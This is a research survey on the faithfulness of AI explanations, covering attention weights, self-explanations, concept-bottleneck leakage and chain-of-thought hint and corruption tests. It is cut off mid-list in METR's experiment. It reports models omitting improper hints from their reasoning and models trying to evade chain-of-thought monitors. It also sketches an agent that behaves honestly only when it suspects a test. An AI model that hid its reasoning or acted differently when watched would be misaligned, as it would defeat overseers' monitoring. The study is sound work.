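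Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain a model's output, mostly using BiLSTMs, an older type of network that reads text in both directions. One model gave a negative movie review a 0.01 probability of being positive, with much of its attention on the word "waste". They found different weights that favored the word "was" and gave the same 0.01. Shuffling the original weights changed the output by a median of only 0.006.

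Across a large set of movie reviews, a BiLSTM's attention had an average rank correlation of 0.37 with a gradient-based measure of word importance. In a simpler network that processed each word separately, the correlation was about 0.65. Jain and Wallace suspected that the BiLSTM's correlation was lower because it mixed the words together before applying attention. There were exceptions, such as a model that predicted diabetes from hospital notes, where moving attention away from a few telling words did change the prediction.

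Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that these experiments detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched for new ones for each text. Nobody had shown that a single trained model would produce all those alternatives. They also argued that a second explanation for a prediction doesn't make the first one false.

Their first experiment tested whether the models needed attention at all. Giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news task, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task. The model could do without attention on the news task, so changing the weights there showed little. Likewise, changing a chain of thought shows little if the model doesn't need it to reach its answer.

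Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained complete models to match the original's predictions while making attention as different as possible. On movie reviews, one such model scored 0.905, against 0.902 for the original, although its attention had diverged by 0.615 out of a maximum of about 0.69. But when they used the weights to guide a simple model that saw each word in isolation, the original weights gave an F1 score of 0.905 and the altered ones 0.700, worse than the 0.863 from equal weights. Ordinary training had apparently put useful information into the attention weights, even though the full model didn't need it there to make the same predictions.

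A developer can build a model that misleads an explainer. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) judged that the attention debate was unlikely to end soon. Both sides were partly right, since attention weights often carry information about the input, but the highlighted word may not have caused the prediction.

### Explanations a model gives of its own answer

A language model can also explain its answer in words. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) classes these self-explanations as post-hoc because the model writes them after making its prediction. The same weights produce both the answer and the explanation, so the model may have information about its decision that an outsider lacks. But the explanation can't change an answer already given, and nothing forces the model to use that information in the explanation.

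Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether post-hoc explanations help an observer predict what the model will do next. For example, a model says whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. An observer, itself a language model, sees the question and answer, then predicts the model's answer for a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If age decided the first answer, a faithful explanation should help the observer when the second patient is older.

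The study covered 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The experiments on the proprietary models took place in January 2026. The study used 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets on subjects such as diabetes, income, staff turnover and moral dilemmas. In six of the datasets, the questions came from existing tables of records, and the two questions in each pair differed in at most two features. The records were real except those on staff turnover, which were synthetic. Five observer models made the predictions.

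Mayne and colleagues report the gain in the observers' accuracy and a normalized version, which divides the gain by the room left for improvement:

normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

For Qwen 3 32B, accuracy rose from 71.2% to 81.4%. The observers had been wrong 28.8% of the time, so the explanations removed about 36% of the errors. Every model's explanations helped on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11.0% to 36.5% after normalization. Results for six of the models show the range:

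| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five observers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

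The last column gives the share of explanations that Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five observers predicted wrongly after seeing them. The share ranged from about 6% to 15% across the ten models they list. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a self-driving car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. With the genders swapped, it chose to swerve. The definition doesn't require that the observers would have been right without the explanation, so some of these answers may have been hard to predict anyway.

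In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, while changes in race, sex or age made little difference, so they didn't seem to be mainly a way of hiding bias. But the moral dilemmas had the lowest normalized gain of any dataset, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B, the gain on the dilemmas was −30.4%, meaning observers did considerably worse with its explanations than without them.

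### Whether the gain comes from self-knowledge

Any sensible explanation might help an observer, whatever its source. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The normalized gain fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the family. For GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. A model with no access to the original's internal computation could therefore provide around nine-tenths of the benefit.

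The remaining advantage is small but consistent, and one example shows where it can come from. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave soon. GPT-5.2 emphasized her short time at the company, while Sonnet emphasized her low salary and entry-level job given her age and education. In a version of the case where she had been there longer and had a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet didn't. All five observers predicted each model's new answer correctly when they saw that model's explanation, and incorrectly when they saw the other model's.

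Some of the gain also comes from correcting the observers' habit of assuming too often that a changed profile would mean a changed answer. When the answer stayed the same, one observer, gpt-oss-20b, wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of cases without the explanation and 18.2% with it. The score also partly reflects the observer, since the two that were most accurate without explanations gained only about 5 points from them, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

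Mayne and colleagues randomly varied whether the model gave the answer or the explanation first, and most of the models could also reason before writing either, so the study doesn't isolate explanations written after the answer. The Gemma models, which have no separate reasoning stage, still had an advantage of 1.7 points when explaining themselves.

### The case against existing tests

In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that a language model has no access to the process behind its output, and that asking for an explanation may alter the decision. They also think most existing tests don't suit self-explanations, because the tests change the input and rely on three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified earlier.

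The first assumption is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. This is hard to apply to language models, because the same model can give different answers and explanations on different runs. The second is that a model treats similar inputs similarly only if its reasoning is similar, but a missing comma can change a language model's answer. The third is that parts of the input contribute independently to the prediction, so deleting an important word should change it. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that models may still predict a sentiment after every emotional word is deleted, because they rely on what they learned in training.

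These objections apply most strongly to tests that delete or insert words. Herrewijnen and colleagues don't discuss prediction tests, and Mayne and colleagues had already addressed some of the same problems. Mayne and colleagues took most questions from existing records instead of editing the inputs, so few of the inputs were unnatural. When they reworded the prompt for Qwen 3 32B on three datasets, the normalized gain stayed between 26.3% and 29.9%. They also estimated how well an observer could do if it always knew the model's most likely answer. For the same model on the full set of questions, randomness would have limited this observer to a normalized gain of 77.8%. The actual gain was 35.6%, so randomness doesn't account for most of the shortfall.

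The second assumption is harder to avoid. Suppose a model correctly reports that it based its first answer on the patient's age, but then bases its second on cholesterol. The observer predicts the second answer wrongly, and the explanation is marked down even though it was accurate about the first. To do well on a prediction test, an explanation therefore has to describe a rule that the model applies consistently, as well as account accurately for one decision.

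Other measures don't easily solve the problem. Dhaini and colleagues found that two recent faithfulness metrics can disagree substantially about which self-explanations are faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend judging explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. But they add that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so the problem of measuring faithfulness remains.

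### Using a prediction test to look for drift

Measuring drift requires running the same test on several saved copies of a model. Mayne and colleagues did this with Olmo 3, whose developers released copies from each stage of training. The normalized gain was flat or falling during the early stages, when the model mainly learned to predict text. It then rose through later training at both model sizes, although one round of instruction tuning lowered it. It reached 34.3% in the largest reasoning model after extended reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. On ordinary questions, rewarding correct answers didn't visibly make this model family's explanations less consistent with its behavior.

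The score can also change because the model's behavior changes. Suppose explanations raise observers' accuracy from 70% to 80% at one stage, and from 85% to 90% at a later stage because the model has become more predictable. The raw gain has halved, but the normalized gain is still a third. Giving observers the earlier copy's explanations for the later copy's answers would help to separate changes in the explanations from changes in behavior. If the old explanations worked just as well, the new ones would contain no useful information about what had changed.

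Rare mismatches are harder to detect. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.2's gain runs from 8.9 to 10.3 points. If further training made its explanations false on one question in 200, accuracy would fall by at most half a point, which could easily be mistaken for noise. Mayne and colleagues accept that an average like this may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case. They also tested only situations in which the models had no clear reason to mislead anyone.

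A false explanation can get a perfect score if it leads to the right predictions. For example, an agent might write honest code only when it suspects a test, and explain each time that it wanted to solve the problem properly. Observers who believed this would predict its behavior correctly whenever it suspected a test. They would predict wrongly only when it didn't, and an evaluator can't easily write questions that the agent won't suspect are tests.

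## Models whose decisions pass through the explanation

Some models compute their output only from the quantities in their explanation, so changing the explanation can change the decision. The best-studied design is the concept bottleneck model, which scores a list of named concepts and then predicts the answer from those scores. A chain of thought would work the same way if the answer depended on nothing but its text. A LIME explanation or a saliency map, by contrast, can be wrong without affecting the prediction it describes.

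### From X-ray to concepts to diagnosis

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, graded knee arthritis from X-rays in two steps:

1. A neural network g takes the X-ray x and scores ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space.
2. A smaller network f takes those ten scores, and nothing else, and predicts the severity of the arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3.

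The whole model is f(g(x)), where g predicts concepts from the input x and f predicts the final answer from those concepts. A second model identified 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing color. Training requires examples that people have labeled with both the concepts and the final answer. Koh and colleagues compared three training methods. In independent training, f learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, f learns from the concept scores of an already trained g. In joint training, g and f learn together, and errors in the final answer also adjust g, so the concepts it reports are shaped partly by the final task.

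| Training | Arthritis grading error (root mean square) | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck made the bird model less accurate, especially without joint training, but did not reduce accuracy on X-rays. Koh and colleagues also tried the bolt-on alternative, training linear probes to read the bird attributes from an ordinary network. The probes got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3.1% to 3.4% for the bottlenecks.

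A person can check that the answer follows from the concepts by correcting one of them and running f again. If a radiologist sees that an apparent bone spur is an image artifact, she can lower that score, and the predicted grade should fall. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the dataset's own labels. Correcting two concepts reduced the grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. But in a joint model trained with very little weight on the concept labels, replacing the scores with the true values made the error slightly larger. The grade still depended on the ten units, but they no longer represented the concepts they were named after.

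*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) describes a test that deliberately supplies wrong concept values and measures how far accuracy drops. If accuracy barely drops, the model is probably getting its information some other way.

### How leakage works

Suppose a bird model has only one concept, black wings, and must tell crows from ravens. Both have black wings, so if g gave only a truthful yes or no, f could do no better than 50% with equal numbers of each species. But g outputs a probability. If it gives ravens 0.97 and crows 0.93, f can identify every bird correctly by using 0.95 as a cutoff, while a person reading the scores would see only that both birds have black wings.

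The concept labels do little to prevent this. A common concept loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. It averages 0.0515 when the two birds get scores of 0.97 and 0.93, and 0.0513 when both get 0.95. The hidden code therefore adds only 0.0002 to the concept loss, while the species loss can fall from 0.69 to almost zero, so joint training strongly favors the code. There is plenty of optimization room even though the decision passes through the report, because training can change the information f gets from a score without changing how a person reads it.

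Researchers call this extra information leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the answer, c the yes-or-no concepts, ĉ the soft scores and H the remaining uncertainty. In the example, knowing that the wings are black leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species, and knowing the exact score leaves none, so the leakage is one bit.

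Leakage can also make correct interventions harmful. If a birdwatcher confirms that a crow's wings are black and sets the score to 1, f will classify the crow as a raven. Confirming the concept for every bird lowers accuracy from 100% to 50%. Koh and colleagues' poorly aligned joint model may have failed in a similar way.

Leakage can occur without joint training. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed this with handwritten digits. The concept network scored whether a digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. After it had finished training, a second network used its scores to predict whether the digit was odd or even. The dataset contained no 4s or 5s, so the correct answer for both concepts was always no, and the second network should have been right 50% of the time. It was right 69% of the time because the scores depended on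 how far each image was from the concept network's boundary for a 4 or a 5, and this distance also carried information about the other digits.

Mahinpei and colleagues also built a task in which the label was whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive. One bottleneck had concept labels for only two of the numbers. With truthful yes-or-no answers for those two, the best possible AUROC is 0.875, because the third number decides the label whenever the other two disagree. The jointly trained bottleneck reached 0.999. Each of its two scores alone predicted the sign of the missing number with an AUROC of about 0.75. Adding a spare unit for the third number didn't help much, since the unit didn't reliably learn it and the other scores still leaked.

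*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) had already reported that learned concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the input. That evidence is weaker because it came from post-hoc explainers.

### Removing leakage or living with it

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would erase the difference between 0.93 and 0.97. Margeloiu's proposed remedy combines these rounded scores, called hard concepts, with independent training. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that this lowers accuracy because g and f can't adjust to each other. In Koh and colleagues' bird experiment, the independently trained model misidentified about four more birds per hundred than the jointly trained one.

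Even hard concepts can leak. Ten arbitrary yes-or-no questions can sort images into 1,024 groups, and Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless questions captured a surprising amount about the digits. Developers can recover accuracy by adding a side channel that carries unlabeled information to f, but *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) points out that this makes the model harder to interpret and corrections less effective. Developers can also represent each concept with a vector instead of one number, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) argues that these vectors tend to leak more. In the test with wrong concept values, a model that used vectors also lost less accuracy than the design proposed in *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, which suggests that the vector model relied less on the named concepts.

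High concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) emphasizes. A more direct check is to shuffle the concept labels among the training images and retrain the model. The shuffled labels are unrelated to the images and their classes, so a model that uses only the labels' meaning should classify no better than chance, which is 10% on a dataset with ten classes. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports no sign of leakage in its own design on this test, but strong leakage in a rival design whose final layer uses continuous concept scores.

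*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Lists of concepts nearly always omit something the task needs, and a model that can use only the listed concepts will then be inaccurate. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes allowing "benign" leakage, in which the extra information stays separate from the part of the representation that a correction changes. To encourage this, training adds a loss for wrong answers the model gives after all the named concepts have been set to their true values.

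With only 22 bird attributes, a model with 500 additional unlabeled units reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck, and it also responded well to corrections. For each species, about 4.3 of its five most heavily weighted units matched those of the independent bottleneck, close to the 4.5 that two independent bottlenecks shared. Without the added loss, the overlap was 2.0. Some other leaky designs trained without that loss almost stopped responding to corrections when the concept list was incomplete.

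These results are good evidence against the claim that leakage necessarily ruins interventions. They give less assurance that a decision did not rest on a hidden reason, since any of the 500 unlabeled units could carry one. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage offers at best an equally partial explanation, with much lower accuracy. That seems right for explaining which species a bird belongs to. But a bottleneck that uses only 22 yes-or-no answers has an advantage in explaining why the model gave its answer, because those answers fully determine its decision, even when the decision is wrong.

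### A language model with a concept layer

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built a concept layer into Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs. They first automatically labeled over a trillion tokens of training text with more than 33,000 concepts, such as topics and tones. Steerling is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in masked tokens and generates text in blocks. Steerling's blocks are 64 tokens long.

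An ordinary model passes its last hidden state h, a vector of activations, straight to the output head. Steerling first splits it into three parts:

h = k + u + ε.

The first part, k, is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts. The second, u, is a similar sum for unnamed concepts that the model learns, and the third, ε, is the remainder. The output head is linear, so each possible token's score, or logit, is a sum of contributions from the three parts. For example, the logit for "goal" might be 5.0, with 3.0 from named concepts (including 2.5 from "sports"), 1.5 from unnamed concepts and 0.5 from the remainder. Removing "sports" and holding everything else fixed would lower the logit to 2.5.

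Madsen and colleagues set two conditions for a faithful attribution:

- **Agreement:** the attribution correctly predicts, within a stated tolerance, how much an intervention will change the output.
- **Validity:** training has prepared the model for the altered state that the intervention creates.

The explanation and the model's behavior agree exactly when someone edits a term in the final sum, as in the "sports" example. Deleting a word to measure its effect may not be a valid test, because most language models aren't trained on text with gaps and may respond to one arbitrarily. Steerling was trained throughout to fill in masked tokens, so a mask can stand for a missing word in a form the model has already processed in training.

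Exact agreement doesn't show how much the output depends on the concepts. The remainder is defined by subtraction, so the three parts would add up to h even if the concept scores were random. Madsen and colleagues therefore measure the share of the output that goes through the concepts, which was 87.6% after mid-training (a second, shorter stage of training). But this figure includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one, so it doesn't show how much went through concepts that a person could read. Removing the remainder would raise the share to 100%, but in a small-scale comparison this hurt capability enough that they kept the remainder.

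Agreement also doesn't show that a concept's label is right. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" unit that also encodes gender. The calculation would correctly predict the effect of removing the unit, but the label would omit gender. They treat accurate labels as a separate requirement. Their fuller definition of inherent interpretability also requires that the units help compute the output and account for enough of it. The layers that determine which concepts are activated can remain opaque.

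### Interventions and drift in Steerling

Madsen and colleagues tested whether they could steer the model's writing by adding a concept's vector to its hidden states. For 72 randomly chosen concepts, another language model scored the presence of the concept and the quality of the text, each from 0 to 2. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
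|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Naming and describing the concept in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering made the concept more prominent than prompting did, but it produced worse text. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts never activated, however strongly the researchers steered. The model had never encountered injected concepts during training, so these interventions were not valid in the paper's terms. Mid-training included practice at responding to injected concepts, and steering improved, but its combined score was still no higher than prompting's earlier score.

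Steerling also shows signs of drift during training. One measure tracks the statistical overlap between the named and unnamed concepts, which should be low if the two carry different information. The overlap stayed low for most of pretraining, then rose sharply in the final third. Madsen and colleagues attribute the rise to heavier masking combined with a schedule that less often replaced the model's predicted concepts with the true labels. Mid-training reduced the overlap from 1.907 to 1.546, but instruction tuning raised it to 2.863. The concept loss stayed at about 0.002 over these stages, so a developer who checked only whether the model detected the right concepts would have missed the change. More overlap makes the split between named and unnamed contributions less informative, though it doesn't prove that any label is wrong.

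Other measures improved. By the end of instruction tuning, 89.3% of the output went through the concepts. A language-model judge rated how well each named concept's label matched the tokens that the concept promoted, and the average rating rose from 3.73 to 3.81 out of 5. This rating can catch a badly mislabeled concept, but it would probably miss a "sports" concept that promoted sports words and also carried other information.

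To measure the cost in capability, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer across three orders of magnitude of compute. They found a small offset that didn't grow with scale. The layer's share of the parameters also shrinks, from about 89% in a 10-million-parameter model to 4% in Steerling. At full size, they compared Steerling with other developers' open models instead of a twin without the layer. The two columns below average different sets of benchmarks:

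| Model | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scored about 11% below the average of its peers, which also included Gemma 7B at 60.4. The instruction-tuned model was about 26% below. These peers used roughly 2 to 16 times as much training compute, so much of the gap may be unrelated to the concept layer. It's hard to say how much without a matched 8-billion-parameter model.

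### Making the circuit readable

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make a model's computation simple enough for people to follow, without using concept labels. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections.

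They then looked for the circuit behind each of 20 simple Python tasks, meaning the smallest set of units that could still do the task when all other units were frozen at their average values. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same training loss.

One circuit closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. An early layer produces one signal that marks any opening quote and a second that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and the second to copy its type. The circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. Freezing the rest of the model preserved performance. In tests across the tasks, removing only the circuits severely damaged performance.

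The researchers' description of a circuit could still be wrong, but they can test it by using it to predict new behavior. Another circuit averaged a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text to measure how deeply a list was nested. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

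*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this work to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights have meanings people can describe, far more than in an ordinary model.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar capability, and Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capability. Circuits for harder tasks are also less tidy. As a possible way to avoid needing so much compute, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's quote-type signal from double to single and translated that change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to output a single quote. Gao and colleagues suggest building sparse counterparts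 for narrow but important behaviors such as deception. The sparse model would then be a bolt-on explainer, and its bridges could become inaccurate if the ordinary model kept training.

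## Chain-of-thought faithfulness measured on finished models

Unlike a concept bottleneck, a chain of thought (CoT) does not guarantee that the model's answer depends only on what is written there. The model can also draw on the prompt and on information in its activations that never appears in the text. Researchers therefore have to measure how much a decision depends on the CoT. They have planted information in the prompt, damaged the CoT, and checked how much a monitor can learn from reading it. These tests detect different things, so their results can look contradictory.

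### Planting a hint

A hint test changes the prompt in a way that changes the answer, then checks whether the CoT mentions the change. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes an influential early version that Turpin and colleagues ran in 2023. Turpin's team reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt's example questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position for the new question, and accuracy dropped by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models never mentioned the pattern in their CoTs, and when it pointed to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for that answer.

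The result rules out the simplest account of a CoT, in which the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer. The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains why. The researchers compared similar cases that differed in the planted pattern. The pattern affected the answers but appeared in none of the CoTs, so it must have affected them in a way the text didn't show.

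Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered D to a question. The researchers then added false metadata giving the answer as C, and the model switched to C without mentioning the metadata. Other hints said that a Stanford professor favored an answer, or that the model had gained unauthorized access to the system and could decide whether to use the answer it found there. When a model used a hint, its CoT mentioned it this often:

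| Hints | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all types | 25% | 39% |
| Types such as unauthorized access | 41% | 19% |

R1 mentioned hints more often overall but less often when they were improper, so an average can be a poor guide to the cases an auditor cares about. CoTs that left out the hint were on average substantially longer than those that included it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

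*Lie to Me* (2026) reports a larger hint test on newer models. A Sonnet model acting as judge and a separate procedure, called the "pipeline," each scored the CoTs.

| Hint type | Cases | Mentioned, per judge | Mentioned, per pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Sycophancy | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
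| Unethical | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The researchers had expected models to mention overt hints more often than subtle ones, but they didn't. By the judge's scores, models mentioned rule-breaking hints (grader and unethical) most and social-pressure hints (consistency and sycophancy) least. By the pipeline's scores, they mentioned sycophancy hints most. The two scoring methods differed by 43 points on the same hint type, so it makes little sense to compare rates from different studies unless they scored mentions the same way.

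Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as a mention, since a CoT can repeat a hint without giving it as a reason. Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, also argue that omitting a hint makes a CoT incomplete, which is different from unfaithful, because any linear account of a network's computation has to leave things out. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the CoTs that the hint test flagged as unfaithful passed other faithfulness measures. Models also mentioned hints far more often when they had a larger reasoning budget.

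A reader can learn about the hint's influence from a CoT that mentions it, though the rest of the text may still be wrong. If the CoT omits the hint, the reader can't see something the answer depended on. This isn't evidence that the model was concealing anything, since copying the letter C from a line of metadata takes no intermediate steps and the model may not have needed to write any out. But the omission still matters to an auditor if the missing fact is that the answer came from unauthorized access.

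### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Researchers can also change the CoT instead of the prompt and see whether the answer changes with it. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this with a 175-billion-parameter chat model in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. In one question, 30% of a fictional population owned a TV, and 24% of those owners had at least four. The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2%.

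To test truncation, the researchers cut a CoT off after each sentence and asked the model for its answer. To test corruption, they had another model insert a mistake and let the original model continue from there. In the TV example, the mistake changed 24% to 20%. The original model then calculated 6%, which wasn't among the choices. It evidently used the corrupted text, because it chose 4.67% even though the correct answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%.

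Lanham and colleagues summarized each test with a score that is close to zero if the edits almost never change the answer and rises as they change it more often. Five of their eight tasks show the range:

| Task | Truncation score | Corruption score | Accuracy without CoT | Accuracy with CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
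| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On AQuA, the CoT changed the final answer more than 60% of the time. On the easy science questions, it did so less than 10% of the time, so most of that reasoning came after the answer was settled. A model can also depend on its CoT while gaining little accuracy from it. Dependence on the CoT was second highest on LogiQA, yet reasoning improved accuracy there by only about one point.

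Two more edits tested whether the model was using the CoT for something a reader couldn't see. Replacing the text with rows of dots didn't improve accuracy, so the extra computing time alone didn't explain the benefit of reasoning. Rewording the text left accuracy about the same, which is evidence against a code hidden in the phrasing. These results apply to the model tested, and Barez and colleagues cite later work in which models trained with meaningless filler text could use it to solve problems they had previously failed.

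Larger models relied less on their reasoning. On seven of the eight tasks, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. On addition problems, reliance fell as models grew and as the sums became easier. A model that can produce the answer without a CoT depends little on it. However, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* points out that the size trend came from a single family of proprietary models. These were also chat models that predate current reasoning models.

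If editing a model's chain of thought changes its answer, the model was probably using the text. But the edited text may be unlike anything the model normally encounters, and Barez and colleagues warn that this alone can make its behavior unreliable. If the answer stays the same, the model didn't need the edited step, though it may have used that step in the original run. In their example, a model still answers 12 after someone deletes "144 = 12 × 12" from its derivation of √144. Networks often have several routes to the same result, and one can take over when another fails.

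Neither outcome shows whether the text matches the model's real reasoning, which Lanham and colleagues acknowledged they had no independent way to know. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tries to narrow this gap by corrupting individual steps and also reading the model's hidden states, to distinguish a real breakdown in reasoning from a superficial change in the output.

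### The case against treating it as an explanation

Barez and colleagues use this evidence to argue that a CoT is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. In their view, a faithful CoT has to meet three conditions:

- **Soundness:** the steps follow correct standards of reasoning.
- **Causal relevance:** changing a step to its opposite would change the conclusion.
- **Completeness:** the text discloses every relevant cause of the answer.

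The planted patterns violate completeness, and steps that can be deleted without changing the answer violate causal relevance. A CoT violates soundness when the model makes an error and corrects it without saying so. For instance, a CoT may calculate a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 and then use the correct value, 13, a few lines later. Following the written steps would give the wrong answer, so the model must have found the right one in some other way.

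They suggest that the underlying problem may be the architecture. A Transformer can recall a memorized fact, match a pattern and calculate a result at the same time, whereas a CoT presents one step after another. If so, the text can describe at most one of several processes that contributed to the answer. They concede that most of the evidence for this comes from smaller models.

In one of their examples, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table, but when asked how it had got the answer, it described the usual method of carrying digits. Because the model gave this explanation after answering, the example provides little evidence about whether reasoning written before an answer contributes to it.

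Their practical concern is that people already rely on these texts. They estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using CoT treated it as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 on medicine and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems. They don't recommend abandoning CoT, which they value as a means of communication, but they ask researchers to verify it by other methods before treating it as an explanation.

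The paper's position is therefore closer to that of CoT monitoring's defenders than its title suggests. Korbak and colleagues, who come from several leading AI companies and research institutes, describe monitorability as a fragile opportunity, and Yoshua Bengio is an author of both papers. The main difference is that Korbak and colleagues ask only for monitorability, not faithfulness.

Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give an example of how monitorability is a weaker standard than faithfulness. A model doing long multiplication may not write down that 2 × 2 = 4. Its CoT is then not fully faithful, but a monitor that can also compute 2 × 2 can still follow it. For this reason, OpenAI cares about faithfulness only insofar as it affects monitorability.

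### When the task requires the reasoning

A model may not mention a cue in its CoT if it can use the cue with little reasoning, but reasoning that the task requires should leave a trace there. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues tested this idea in *When chain of thought is necessary, language models struggle to evade monitors* (2025), using models that were trying to avoid detection. According to the summary in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), the models struggled to evade the monitor when tasks were hard enough that they needed the CoT to complete them.

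METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tested the same idea by modifying Anthropic's hint test. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) starts from the question of whether a CoT contains enough information for monitoring in practice. The experiment worked as follows:

1. Choose math problems that the model failed in all of ten attempts, with whole-number answers that it is unlikely to guess.
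2. Add a clue to the answer. The researchers wrote 131 clues, from plain statements to puzzles.
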